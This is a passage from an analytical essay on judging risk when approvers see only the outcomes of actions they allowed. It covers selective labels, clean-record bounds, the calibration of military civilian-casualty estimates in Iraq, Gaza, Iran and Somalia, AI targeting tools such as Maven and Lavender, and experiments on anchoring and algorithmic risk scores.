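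*Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) proves that even unlimited data of the same kind can leave such a range, and calculates how far an added assumption narrows it. One such assumption is a limit on how much the odds of harm can differ between approved and refused cases that look alike. If 1% of the approved cases did harm, and the odds for similar refused cases differ by at most a factor of five, then the rate among the refused cases is between about 0.2% and 4.8%. The factor of five cannot be estimated from the records, so someone has to justify it on other grounds.

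Selective labels can also corrupt a tool that learns from its record. Suppose a tool correctly gives each of 100 actions a 20% chance of harm. An attentive approver refuses 15 of the 20 harmful ones and 5 harmless ones. Of the 80 that go ahead, 5 do harm, or about 6%. The approver's refusals lowered the rate, but an engineer who compares forecasts with outcomes concludes that the tool is too pessimistic and lowers its forecast to 6%. Approvers then relax and allow all of another 100 such actions, and 20 do harm. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) argues more generally that retraining a model only on the cases it accepted can train it toward the wrong goal.

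The error can also go the other way. Antler, an economist at Tel Aviv University, models a decision-maker who sees that selected projects turn out worse than estimated, mistakenly blames biased estimates for a gap that selection caused, and marks all the estimates down. This looks like pessimism, and the error reinforces itself because the marked-down estimates determine which projects enter the record next. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022), in *What causes post-decision disappointment?*, therefore estimate separately how much of the disappointment comes from biased estimates and how much from selection.

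An organisation can still test whether the actions it approved at an estimated 1% risk of harm did harm about 1% of the time. This shows whether it is approving too many actions, but not whether it is refusing too many.

Comparing approvers who differ in leniency provides more information. Suppose a court assigns cases at random, and of every 100 defendants one judge releases 90 and a stricter judge releases 70. Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, called contraction, starts with the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are all known. An algorithm removes the 20 with the highest predicted risk, and the researchers compare the failure rate among the remaining 70 with that among the strict judge's 70. The comparison is fair only if the two judges get similar defendants, and it can't show how the 10 defendants whom even the lenient judge detained would have behaved if released. More generally, *Learning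 with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) shows that the most lenient approver gives the tightest lower limit on the hidden risk.

If a tool decides alone, there may be no differences between approvers to exploit. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) studies automatic gates that release or reject software changes based on a test score. Once such a gate is running, no one measures the outcomes of its decisions, and the link between score and outcome can weaken without anyone noticing. Schultzberg proposes picking some of the gate's decisions at random and running a proper experiment on them.

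Random audits of approvals are usually acceptable because they only add scrutiny. Randomly approving refused actions to find out whether the refusals were right is harder to justify. A company might run a refused command on a copy of its system, but a commander cannot bomb a sample of apartment blocks as a test.

When refused or unrecorded cases have outcomes that someone could look up, choosing carefully which ones to look up removes more of the ambiguity. Mansouri tested this on loans by hiding known repayments. Recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes at random removed 16% of the ambiguity, while recovering those that mattered most removed a median of 61%. This method can't be applied to a strike that never took place, because it has no outcome to recover.

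### How much a clean record proves

People who approve actions with a small risk of serious harm often have a record with no harm in it. If each action has a probability p of doing harm, the chance of n cases without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for p. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this formula to surgeons for any n above 30.

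Supporting a claim that the risk is under 1% takes about 300 cases without harm, and a claim of under 0.1% takes about 3,000. If one case is harmful, the 1% claim requires about 470 cases. A military command that carried out ten comparable strikes a month would need 25 years to collect 3,000 cases, while a software company might collect them in an afternoon.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a dye for medical scans that had caused no serious reactions in its first 167 patients. The upper limit on its rate of serious reactions is 3/167, or 1.8%. The old dye caused serious reactions in 0.15% of patients, so the new one could still be 12 times as dangerous.

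The formula assumes that the cases are independent, that they all carry the same risk, and that someone would have noticed any harm. Three hundred runs of one command on one server are not independent, and count as closer to one case than to 300. After an update to the agent, the old record describes a different system, which may carry a different risk. A clean record for strikes may only mean that nobody visited the sites to check for harm.

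Putting the upper limit into the expected-harm rule as if it were the probability would also be a mistake. Winkler and colleagues show how this can backfire with the case of Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, who tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 babies had correctly tested negative. Using the seemingly cautious upper limit of 3/13,000 as the false-positive rate makes a false alarm look more likely, and so puts the chance that Casey was ill at only 1.8%. With their best estimate of the rate, 1 in 14,000, the chance was 5.3%.

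They recommend combining the record with what people knew beforehand, and using the average of the resulting distribution as the estimate. For the dye, they start from an expected risk equal to the old dye's and a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%. The 167 clean cases then bring the estimate down to 0.022%. That is about 80 times lower than the 3/n upper limit, and much of the difference comes from the starting assumption. An approver who receives such a number should also be told the assumption behind it. When nobody can defend an assumption, the practical remedy is to make no claim stronger than 3/n supports.

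### Many small risks

Suppose an approver allows 1,000 actions, each with an estimated 0.1% chance of harm, and the estimate is exactly right. If the actions are independent, the chance that none does harm is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%, so the chance of at least one harm is 63%. An approver who looks at the actions one at a time would be right to expect no harm from each, even though at least one of them will probably do harm.

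The expected number of harmful actions is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, whether or not the actions are independent. But if a single hidden flaw affects all of them, there might be a 99.9% chance that none does harm and a 0.1% chance that all 1,000 do. The probability of any harm is then much lower than the 63% for independent actions, but any harm that did occur would involve all 1,000 actions instead of probably only a few.

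If each action's benefit exceeds its expected harm, the same is true of all 1,000 together, so accumulation alone is not a reason to refuse. It becomes a problem when someone chose the threshold because the risk "practically never" happens, without counting how often people would use that threshold, or when the harm is so bad that even one occurrence is intolerable.

A threshold for single actions can also be bypassed by splitting a large action into smaller ones. With an NCV of 10, a strike with 12 expected casualties needs higher approval, but two strikes with 6 each do not. This can happen unintentionally, since large operations normally consist of many small steps. The remedy is to add up the estimates for related actions and limit the total for a campaign or for an agent's whole session.

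To keep the chance of any harm across 1,000 independent actions to 5%, each action's risk must be about 0.005%. By the 3/n formula, it would take nearly 60,000 cases without harm to show a risk that low from the record alone.

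## Casualty estimates compared with what happened

To find out whether its estimates are calibrated, the US military would need to compare the casualties that analysts forecast for each strike with the casualties that followed. The Joint Staff's Joint Civilian Casualty Study called for this comparison in 2010, and a follow-on study repeated the call in 2018. Larry Lewis of the research group CNA helped write both. The 2018 study found that the estimation process "has never been calibrated with real world data", as Defense Daily reported. Lewis and his colleagues expected errors in both directions. Correcting overestimates would allow strikes that commanders were refusing unnecessarily, and correcting underestimates would save lives.

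Nobody had tested the software either. A 2019 Air Force document described a program called DCiDE as mandatory for collateral damage analysis. When Defense Daily asked in 2021 how effective it was, Lewis replied that "we don't really have an answer". He blamed a lack of money and said no one in the Pentagon was responsible for such work.

Pentagon spokesman Mike Howard told Defense Daily later that year that civilian casualties have too many causes, such as the enemy's conduct and the circumstances of each operation, for statistics on one tool to be practical. This is a fair objection to claiming that DCiDE saves lives, because showing that would require knowing how many people would have died without it. But researchers could check calibration by comparing forecasts with casualties, without knowing why anyone was hurt. Lewis called such statistics practical, and necessary because he and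 his colleagues had already seen differences between predicted and actual outcomes.

Counting the casualties is the harder part. Marc Garlasco, a former targeting officer, told Defense Daily that the military had stopped its ground investigations in 2015, so nobody compared anticipated deaths with actual ones. He had investigated air strikes in dangerous places for the United Nations and thought the Pentagon could do the same.

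### The figure of under 1%

The most favourable numbers come from *The U.S. Practice of Collateral Damage Estimation and Mitigation* (McNeal, 2011), which reported that fewer than 1% of pre-planned operations that followed the process caused collateral damage. Failure to identify the target correctly accounted for 70% of those cases, and weapon malfunctions for 22%. In the other 8%, a commander had knowingly accepted civilian harm in exchange for the military advantage.

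Gregory McNeal, a law professor at Pepperdine University, drew on interviews, training materials, court documents, leaked files and press accounts. In *Guest Post*, his summary for the legal site Lawfare, he specifies that the figures concern operations under Central Command, which covers the Middle East and Afghanistan. He does not give the number of operations or explain who decided what had caused each incident in either text. The underlying data are not public, and McNeal adds the condition "assuming my statistics and description are accurate".

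If these figures are accurate, 92% of the harmful cases arose from wrong targets or malfunctions, which the estimate excludes by assumption. Better population tables would have prevented almost none of these cases. Deliberate trade-offs would have caused harm in fewer than one operation in 1,250.

The breakdown's three causes add up to 100%, however, which leaves no room for strikes in which the target was correctly identified and the bomb worked, but civilians were present whom nobody expected. Lewis described this as "a systematic problem" in strikes on buildings. Either McNeal's data contained no such cases, or they were counted under another heading, or nobody had found them.

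The low overall rate is also weak evidence that the estimates were good. McNeal writes that in Afghanistan around 2010, a pre-planned strike with even one expected civilian casualty needed approval from the Secretary of Defense or higher, whereas in Iraq around 2005 the limit was 30. A strict limit removes most of the dangerous strikes from the record. Many of the remaining strikes will be attacks on isolated positions, which would hurt no civilians regardless of how analysts made their estimates.

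Chris Woods, then director of the monitoring group Airwars, told Defense Daily that there is "strong evidence" that lower limits lead to less civilian harm. That is plausible, but commanders also tend to set strict limits for slower campaigns, so the limits may not be the only cause of the reduction.

McNeal's rate also leaves out attacks in support of troops under fire, which often leave too little time for the full process. One such attack was the Mosul strike of March 2017, among the deadliest of the campaign, in which more than 100 civilians died after a bomb set off hidden explosives. Planners made no informal estimate just before the strike, so there is no forecast to compare with the deaths. They made none because the two snipers were an immediate threat to Iraqi forces within 65 metres, and earlier surveillance had suggested that civilians were unlikely to be in the building. Bad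 weather had stopped video surveillance for two days. The investigating officer, Matthew Isler, concluded that the general who approved the strike did not know about the civilians and would have refused if he had. John Emery, a scholar of military ethics, blamed the military for "not conducting proper CDE".

Commanders can learn from outcomes even without testing the formula. A special operations task force in Afghanistan noticed that air strikes on compounds in support of ground troops were more likely to hurt civilians. Its commander restricted such strikes, and McNeal reports that incidents fell sharply. The NATO-led force later adopted a similar rule across the country.

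### What reporters found at the bomb sites

For *The Uncounted* (New York Times Magazine, 2017), Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq to count casualties. They tried to find every strike in three areas that Islamic State had held, so that they could calculate a rate rather than just collect bad cases, and identified 103. They interviewed witnesses and survivors, examined the wreckage and compared what they found with satellite images and the records of the US-led coalition.

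The reporters found that about one strike in five had killed civilians. The coalition had acknowledged civilian deaths in 89 of more than 14,000 strikes, or one in 157, so the reporters' rate was 31 times as high. In about half of the strikes that killed civilians, they could find no Islamic State target nearby.

Three areas near Mosul are not a random sample of a war across two countries. Even a random sample of 103 strikes would leave a range of roughly 13% to 28% from chance alone. The coalition could also count several bombs on neighbouring buildings as one strike, so the two rates may not use quite the same unit. These problems could shrink the gap, but it is hard to see how they could explain a factor of 31. The official rate of 0.6% is also similar to McNeal's "under 1%". His figures come from other operations and may be right, but an official rate that low can coexist with a far higher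 actual rate.

Khan's *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (2021) draws on her visits to more than 100 sites and on 1,311 military assessments she obtained of alleged civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018. The military had judged 216 of the allegations credible. Its investigators had almost never gone to the scene or spoken to survivors.

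The military's documents cited misidentification in only 4% of cases. At the sites Khan visited, it was a major factor in 17% of incidents, which accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. These sites were not a random sample either, since she chose them from places where somebody had alleged harm. With McNeal's 70%, the three estimates of how often misidentification is to blame range from 4% to 70%, but they come from different wars, kinds of strike and methods of investigation. They provide very little basis for estimating the risk of a wrong target. Khan also found many strikes in which the target was real but the military had failed to see the civilians, the kind of case missing from McNeal's list.

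In 2022 RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, published *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures*, a review by Michael McNerney and colleagues that Congress had ordered. The researchers used policies, records and interviews and did not survey bomb sites, so the study does not give its own casualty rate. They found that the military's assessments often rested on incomplete information, that intelligence staff focused on the enemy and had little capacity left to work out where civilians were, and that the department was not adequately organised, trained or equipped to deal with civilian harm. These findings help to explain how the official count could be so low.

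### How undercounting makes an estimate look good

Suppose analysts forecast 50 casualties across a hundred strikes, and the strikes cause 250. The forecast is too low by a factor of five, but if investigators find only 50 of the casualties, it will look correct.

| Forecast | True casualties | Share that investigators find | Recorded casualties | How the forecast looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 250 | 100% | 250 | Five times too low |
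| 50 | 250 | 20% | 50 | Accurate |
| 50 | 50 | 20% | 10 | Five times too high |

In the last row, the forecast is right, but the record makes it look far too cautious. An engineer who adjusted the forecasts to match the record would cut future estimates to a fifth of their proper value.

Comparing the estimates with the military's own casualty records, the easiest way to answer the calls of 2010 and 2018, could therefore do harm. The outcomes have to come from an investigation that finds most of the victims, or at least one whose rate of missing them is known.

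The undercount can be very large. In July 2016, US special operations forces bombed what they took to be Islamic State staging areas near the Syrian village of Tokhar and reported 85 dead fighters. The coalition later accepted that between 7 and 24 civilians had died among the fighters. Khan found that the bombs had hit houses where families were sheltering and that more than 120 villagers had died. Amnesty International and Airwars jointly counted more than 1,600 civilian deaths in the 2017 battle of Raqqa, about ten times the number the coalition had admitted at the time.

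Civilian casualties also go unrecorded most often in the strikes with the lowest forecasts. Analysts who see no civilians in the drone video forecast zero. If someone later alleges that civilians died, a reviewer may reject the allegation after seeing no civilians in the same video. The forecast and the recorded outcome then agree because they come from the same evidence, which makes the estimates appear to rank strikes accurately by harm.

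Outside counts also contain errors. Local sources may describe a dead fighter as a civilian or blame the wrong air force, so Airwars publishes a minimum and a maximum. But an organisation that judges its own strikes from the air is much more likely to miss bodies under rubble than to count deaths that didn't happen.

### Occupancy estimates in Gaza

The most detailed public account of how an army guessed who was inside a building comes from anonymous Israeli officers and concerns the war in Gaza, which began after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Yuval Abraham interviewed six intelligence officers for *'Lavender'*, which +972 Magazine and Local Call published in April 2024.

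The officers said that software estimated how many people had lived in a house before the war from the building's size and lists of residents. It then reduced this number by the share of residents who the army believed had left the neighbourhood. If the army believed half had left, a house with ten residents counted as five. In earlier operations the army had watched houses to see who was inside, but it now skipped this step to save time. One officer told Abraham that the model had no connection with reality, and recalled the bombing of a house in which several families were hiding without the army's knowledge.

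Such a model can go wrong even when the evacuation figure is right, because people who flee one house often crowd into another. If five of a house's ten residents have left and two displaced families of seven people each have moved in, the house holds 19 people. The model's estimate is still five, so the strike would pass a limit of 15.

The timing of the strikes makes this worse. According to the officers, another system alerted them when a targeted man entered his family's home, and the army often struck then, usually at night. When half of a neighbourhood has left, half the households may be gone and the other half complete. If so, a man who triggers an alert by coming home probably belongs to a household that stayed, and the right estimate for his house would be close to ten.

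Patrick Kingsley, Natan Odenheimer and colleagues at the New York Times reached a similar finding in *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* (December 2024). They reviewed dozens of military records and interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including over 25 who had helped to vet, approve or strike targets. They reported that the military often relied on a crude model based on mobile phone use across a wider neighbourhood, rather than on surveillance of the targeted building. Phone use may be a fair guide to how many people remain in a district, but it is a poor guide to how many are in one basement, particularly when the power and the network keep failing.

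Both investigations reported casualty limits far above earlier practice. Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior fighter, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. The Times described an order of 7 October that let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk. In earlier conflicts, many strikes had gone ahead only if officers expected to hurt no civilians, and a limit of ten or more had been rare. A further order capped the total across all strikes at 500 civilians a day, but the army dropped the cap after two days. In November 2023 it began to tighten some of the rules.

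Lavender scored Gaza's residents on how likely they were to be fighters. The officers said the army approved its use after checking several hundred of its selections and finding about 90% of them correct. They often spent about 20 seconds on a selection before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. If the 90% figure was right, about one target in ten was not a fighter, and he would have been missing from the civilian estimate for his own house.

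Israel's military disputed much of this. It told Abraham that it does not use an AI system to identify fighters or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence. It said that officers assess each strike individually, use various methods to estimate collateral damage as accurately as possible, and do not attack when the expected harm is excessive. It acknowledged to the Times that its rules had changed after 7 October, but said that its forces had followed the law.

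Nobody outside the military can compare the estimated deaths with the actual deaths for each strike, and probably nobody inside it can either. Abraham's sources said that in earlier wars, intelligence staff checked after a strike whether the target was dead and how many civilians had died with him. The army abolished this check for junior fighters whom the AI had marked, to save time.

### The school in Minab

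On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Airwars (2026) identified by name at least 157 people who died, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. Its researchers rebuilt family trees from dozens of sources, and they count a name from a government list toward the minimum only after finding it in an independent source. Iranian state media had reported 168 dead, but the local prosecutor lowered the count to 156 in April. By June the United States had not officially admitted harming civilians, though it had said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a Revolutionary Guard base.

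The school stood less than 100 yards from a Guard naval installation and had once been inside its perimeter. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images shows that a wall went up between the two some time between 2013 and 2016, according to Air Force Times. The school had its own website. In March two people familiar with the matter told Reuters (2026) that outdated targeting data may have led to the strike.

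Later reports explain how the data stayed out of date. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which cites the Los Angeles Times, an analyst had noticed the changes at the site years earlier, but the note went into a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, dates the note to 2019 and adds that a 2018 satellite image already showed a football pitch and playground markings.

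How far AI contributed is in dispute. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the US military used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence feeds and helps staff plan strikes, to identify priority targets across the campaign. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every minute and a half. Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI was one of several causes, and that some staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, which it did not do for Minab. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It has since added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target.

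Other officials blamed people, telling The New York Times (2026) that the error looked like a familiar human one and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that reviewers who had only the old information would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military. But three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. The two accounts of the software are hard to reconcile unless the warnings were about the file's age and staff expected Maven to compare the file's contents with newer images.

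None of these accounts describes a casualty estimate for the strike, by software or by an analyst. If somebody did make one, it would not have counted the children, because it would have assumed that the building was still military, which had been false for about ten years.

According to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, a UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that US forces had aimed at the school building and had not hit it by accident with missiles meant for the neighbouring base. The forces may still have relied on stale intelligence, because they could have aimed at the building without knowing it was a school. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of "launching an indiscriminate attack". The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that the Pentagon opened its own investigation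 in March and interviewed service members who had taken part in the strike, but has not released the results.

### Somalia before and after Project Maven

Minab is a single case, whereas Airwars and the Intercept tried to detect AI's effect across a whole campaign. Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the Maven software, began as computer vision that picks out people and vehicles in drone video. It arrived in Somalia in December 2017. The number of strikes that used it is classified, so *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) compares all alleged US strikes in the two years before that date with all those in the two years after. The table's strike and death figures come from Bot Mutiny's summary of the analysis, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

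| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from the increase in strikes and 19 from strikes being deadlier. The share of strikes that were harmful also rose, but this is based on roughly 9 cases before and a little over 30 after, so the rise could easily be due to chance.

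Other things changed at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", and his administration loosened rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised the toll without AI. Maven may have contributed by finding more targets, which was one of its purposes, but a before-and-after comparison cannot separate its effect from the others. A comparison with a similar campaign that did not get Maven would help, as would a list of the strikes that used it.

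Shabibi concludes only that there is no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, not that AI killed civilians. The data support this conclusion, but they are also compatible with a modest benefit from Maven that the looser rules outweighed.

Maven's role in one strike is known. During the 2019 raid on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, the software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. He said that he and his two friends were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. No account suggests that Maven estimated the harm or identified the people inside the vehicle for the commander.

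### The Pentagon's civilian-harm programme

In 2022 the Pentagon set out to fix several of these problems with its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response plan, which provided for a new centre on civilian protection, specialist staff in the military's commands, better records, and measures to reduce misidentification. An instruction in December 2023 made much of the plan standing policy.

The programme had little time to produce results before the Trump administration ended it in 2025. Allam reports that Central Command's civilian-harm team went from ten people to one. An official told Bowman and Brumfiel (2026) that commands were using their own budgets to pay analysts for work that the Pentagon had once planned centrally. According to Erfan's summary of the Bloomberg investigation, no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Current and former officials told Allam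 that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the past year. They may be right, since such staff could have asked for a comparison of old and new satellite images, but nobody measured the programme's effect while it existed.

In July, *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up civilian-harm work. An assistant may help a small staff get through more allegations, but it cannot identify deaths that nobody recorded.

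Some official counting continues because Congress requires it. In a report that became public in August 2026, the Pentagon accepted that two strikes in Yemen in 2025 had killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). If researchers had the forecasts for those two strikes, they could make a small start on the comparison recommended in the Joint Staff's 2010 study. For Somalia, they lack even the official outcomes. Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, and it had announced at least 104 strikes there in 2026 by the end of November, according to DeCamp's *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026).

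## Experiments on people who see a number before they decide

To find out how an estimate affects approvers, researchers have to give similar people the same case with different numbers, or no number, and compare their answers. They have rarely done this with soldiers. Whittemore (2016), in *Proportionality Decision Making in Targeting*, found almost no publicly available studies of cognitive bias in targeting decisions. Most of the evidence comes from lawyers, surgeons, students and paid online participants.

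### Anchoring on wheels and dice

In the best-known anchoring experiment, described in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974), people watched a wheel of fortune produce a number between 0 and 100. They said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than this number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group whose number was 10, and 45% in the group whose number was 65. The estimates differed by 20 points, a little over a third of the 55-point difference between the numbers. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

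People also anchor on numbers that nobody has suggested as an estimate. When offered two bets, most people preferred a 50% chance of winning to a bet that required drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag in which 10% were red. The second bet wins 52% of the time. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people start from the 10% and don't adjust far enough, and that they underestimate how often a system with many parts will fail for the same reason. An approver who sees a 0.1% risk on each of a thousand actions may similarly underestimate the chance that at least one of them causes harm.

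People also tend to make ranges too narrow. When people gave ranges they thought had a 98% chance of containing the true value, the value fell outside about 30% of the time. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this partly to people starting from a best estimate and moving too little in each direction. So an analyst who adds a margin of error to a finished casualty estimate may well make the margin too narrow.

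Lawyers are used to ignoring irrelevant information, so they are a harder test of whether a number affects decisions. In *Playing dice with criminal sentences*, Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) gave legal professionals the file of a woman caught shoplifting for the twelfth time (procedure described in Englich 2006, *Blind or Biased?*). In one experiment, judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience read that the prosecutor demanded either three or nine months on probation, and that this number was random. Those who saw nine gave longer sentences. In another, junior lawyers produced the demand themselves by throwing dice loaded to give the same two numbers. Although 79% called the number irrelevant to their decision, it still affected their sentences. Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* gives the averages as about eight months after a nine and five after a three,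 a difference half as large as that between the two demands.

More realistic anchors also influenced decisions. *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes an experiment in which trial judges considered a sentencing demand from a computer science student playing the prosecutor. Judges who considered a demand for 34 months gave sentences almost 8 months longer than those who considered a demand for 12 months. Englich reviews other experiments in which a journalist's question or a heckler's shout from the public seats had a similar effect. Experienced judges were as biased as junior lawyers but felt more certain. Even defence lawyers moved their recommendations towards the prosecutor's demand, apparently without noticing. This suggests that a colleague assigned to argue against a strike may also be influenced by the estimate.

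Limits can also act as anchors. Englich cites experiments in which a cap on damages raised awards, and others in which high caps on punitive damages made awards larger and more variable. A casualty threshold might work the same way. Twelve expected casualties could look moderate under an NCV of 20 but alarming under an NCV of 5. This is conjecture, since the experiments on caps concerned money.

### How large the effect is

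*Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, by Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, combined 29 studies with 8,549 participants. In studies with a control group, the anchor moved judgments by 0.58 standard deviations. In studies without one, the effect was 0.91, probably because they compare a high anchor with a low one, which combines the pull in both directions. At 0.91, the average person in the high group gives a larger number than about 82% of the low group. The researchers found signs of publication bias, which would make both figures too high.

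A broader analysis, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, covers 2,601 effects from many fields. High and low anchors produced judgments 0.825 standard deviations apart, and the difference remained large after correcting for extensive publication bias. But the effect was smaller, or absent, when the anchor was a random number or measured something different from the judgment. An earlier version of the paper, *50 Years of Anchoring*, also reports a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people, in which paying participants for accuracy did not change the anchoring effect.

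The finding on random numbers casts some doubt on the wheel and dice experiments, and so do experiments on prices. *On the effect of anchoring on valuations* (2020) found that a random anchor had no effect on how much people valued goods. In *Anchoring in Economics*, Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020) examined 53 studies of what people would pay or accept for something, and noted that the effects were strong in early studies but weaker and less consistent in later ones.

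These findings offer an approver little reassurance, because a casualty estimate comes from a trained analyst and measures what the commander is judging. It therefore has none of the features that weakened anchoring in the large analysis.

### When moving towards the number is right

Unlike a judge who sees a dice roll, a commander who sees a competent estimate should take it into account. If the estimate is accurate, moving towards it improves the commander's judgment, so researchers who measure only the movement can't distinguish improvement from bias.

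How far to move depends on how accurate each side is. Suppose a commander studies the file and expects 20 casualties, and the commander's guesses have a typical error of 6. The analyst's estimate is 8, and the analyst's estimates have a typical error of 3. If neither is biased and their errors are independent, the best combination gives the analyst's figure a weight of

**6² / (6² + 3²) = 0.8**

and the combined estimate is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 8 = 10.4. The commander should come down by almost ten casualties, which from the outside would look like severe anchoring. The calculation requires the commander to form a view before seeing the 8, however. A commander who reads the 8 first may arrive at 12 from the same file, and combining 12 with 8 would count the analyst's number twice.

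How anchoring works also matters, and psychologists disagree about it. Bystranowski and colleagues describe two leading theories. In one, people consider whether the anchor could be right, which brings to mind facts that fit it. A commander who has read "8" would notice the dark windows and overlook the washing on the roof. In the other, the anchor changes how people use the scale but not what they believe. The commander would write down a lower number but might make the same decision as without the anchor. The evidence doesn't favour either theory, and each may explain some cases.

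Several designs can separate useful updating from error, though each leaves a doubt.

| Design | What would count as an error | What stays in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A number that people know is random | Any movement towards it | Whether people treat real estimates the same way |
| The same number from a good source and a poor one | Equal movement towards both | Whether people believed the description of the source |
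| Estimates scored against real outcomes | Less accuracy with the number than without it | Whether decisions improved |
| Wrong advice mixed with right advice | People give up correct answers | Whether following the advice was reasonable given what they knew |
| Estimates and decisions measured separately | Decisions that don't fit the change in estimates | Whether stated estimates match beliefs |

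The dice experiment uses the first design and shows a clear error. Most studies of risk scores use the third design, and a few use the last.

### Scores in bail and loan decisions

Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, asked online participants to predict whether defendants would reoffend or miss court and whether borrowers would default. They judged the results by accuracy, reliability and fairness. Seeing an algorithm's estimate made people's predictions more accurate, which partly supports the objection that moving towards a good number helps. But people were poor at telling when the algorithm was wrong, and when they departed from its estimate, they usually did so in the wrong cases.

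Green and Chen found in *Disparate Interactions* that volunteers were 36% more likely to go above the tool's estimate for black defendants than for white ones, and about 22% less likely to go below it. Even when volunteers saw the tool's prediction, they predicted less accurately than the tool alone.

These experiments concern estimates of risk. A judge also has to decide how much weight to give that risk against the defendant's liberty, and a better estimate doesn't settle that question. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) tested whether a score changes that weight as well.

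Perceived risk is hard to measure because asking people to estimate a risk before they decide makes them think about risk. Green and Chen therefore used separate groups. About a quarter of their 2,140 online volunteers estimated the risk for 40 people each. The rest made decisions about 30 people each, either whether to release or detain a defendant or whether to approve or refuse a home improvement loan. In each group, some volunteers saw a risk score between 0% and 100%, without a recommendation, and others saw no score. Green and Chen used the first group's average estimate for each defendant or borrower to approximate the risk that the second group perceived.

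| | Bail, no score | Bail, with score | Loans, no score | Loans, with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimated risk | 40.6% | 38.9% | 38.5% | 24.3% |
| Quality of estimates (1 is perfect) | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Detained or refused | 44.5% | 42.1% | 22.1% | 23.1% |

The quality measure is one minus the Brier score, so someone who always answers 50% gets 0.75. In the bail cases, seeing the number therefore only raised people to the level they would have reached by always answering 50%.

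In the loan experiment, people who saw the score estimated borrowers' risk 14 points lower on average, but deciders who saw it refused about as many loans as deciders who didn't. At an estimated risk of 30%, a decider had an 8.7% chance of refusing the loan without the score and an 18.8% chance with it. In a simulation where the score changed only the estimates, refusals fell from 22.2% to 14.9%. When the simulation also included the change in how people weighed risk, refusals were 23.2%, so that change cancelled the whole benefit of the better estimates.

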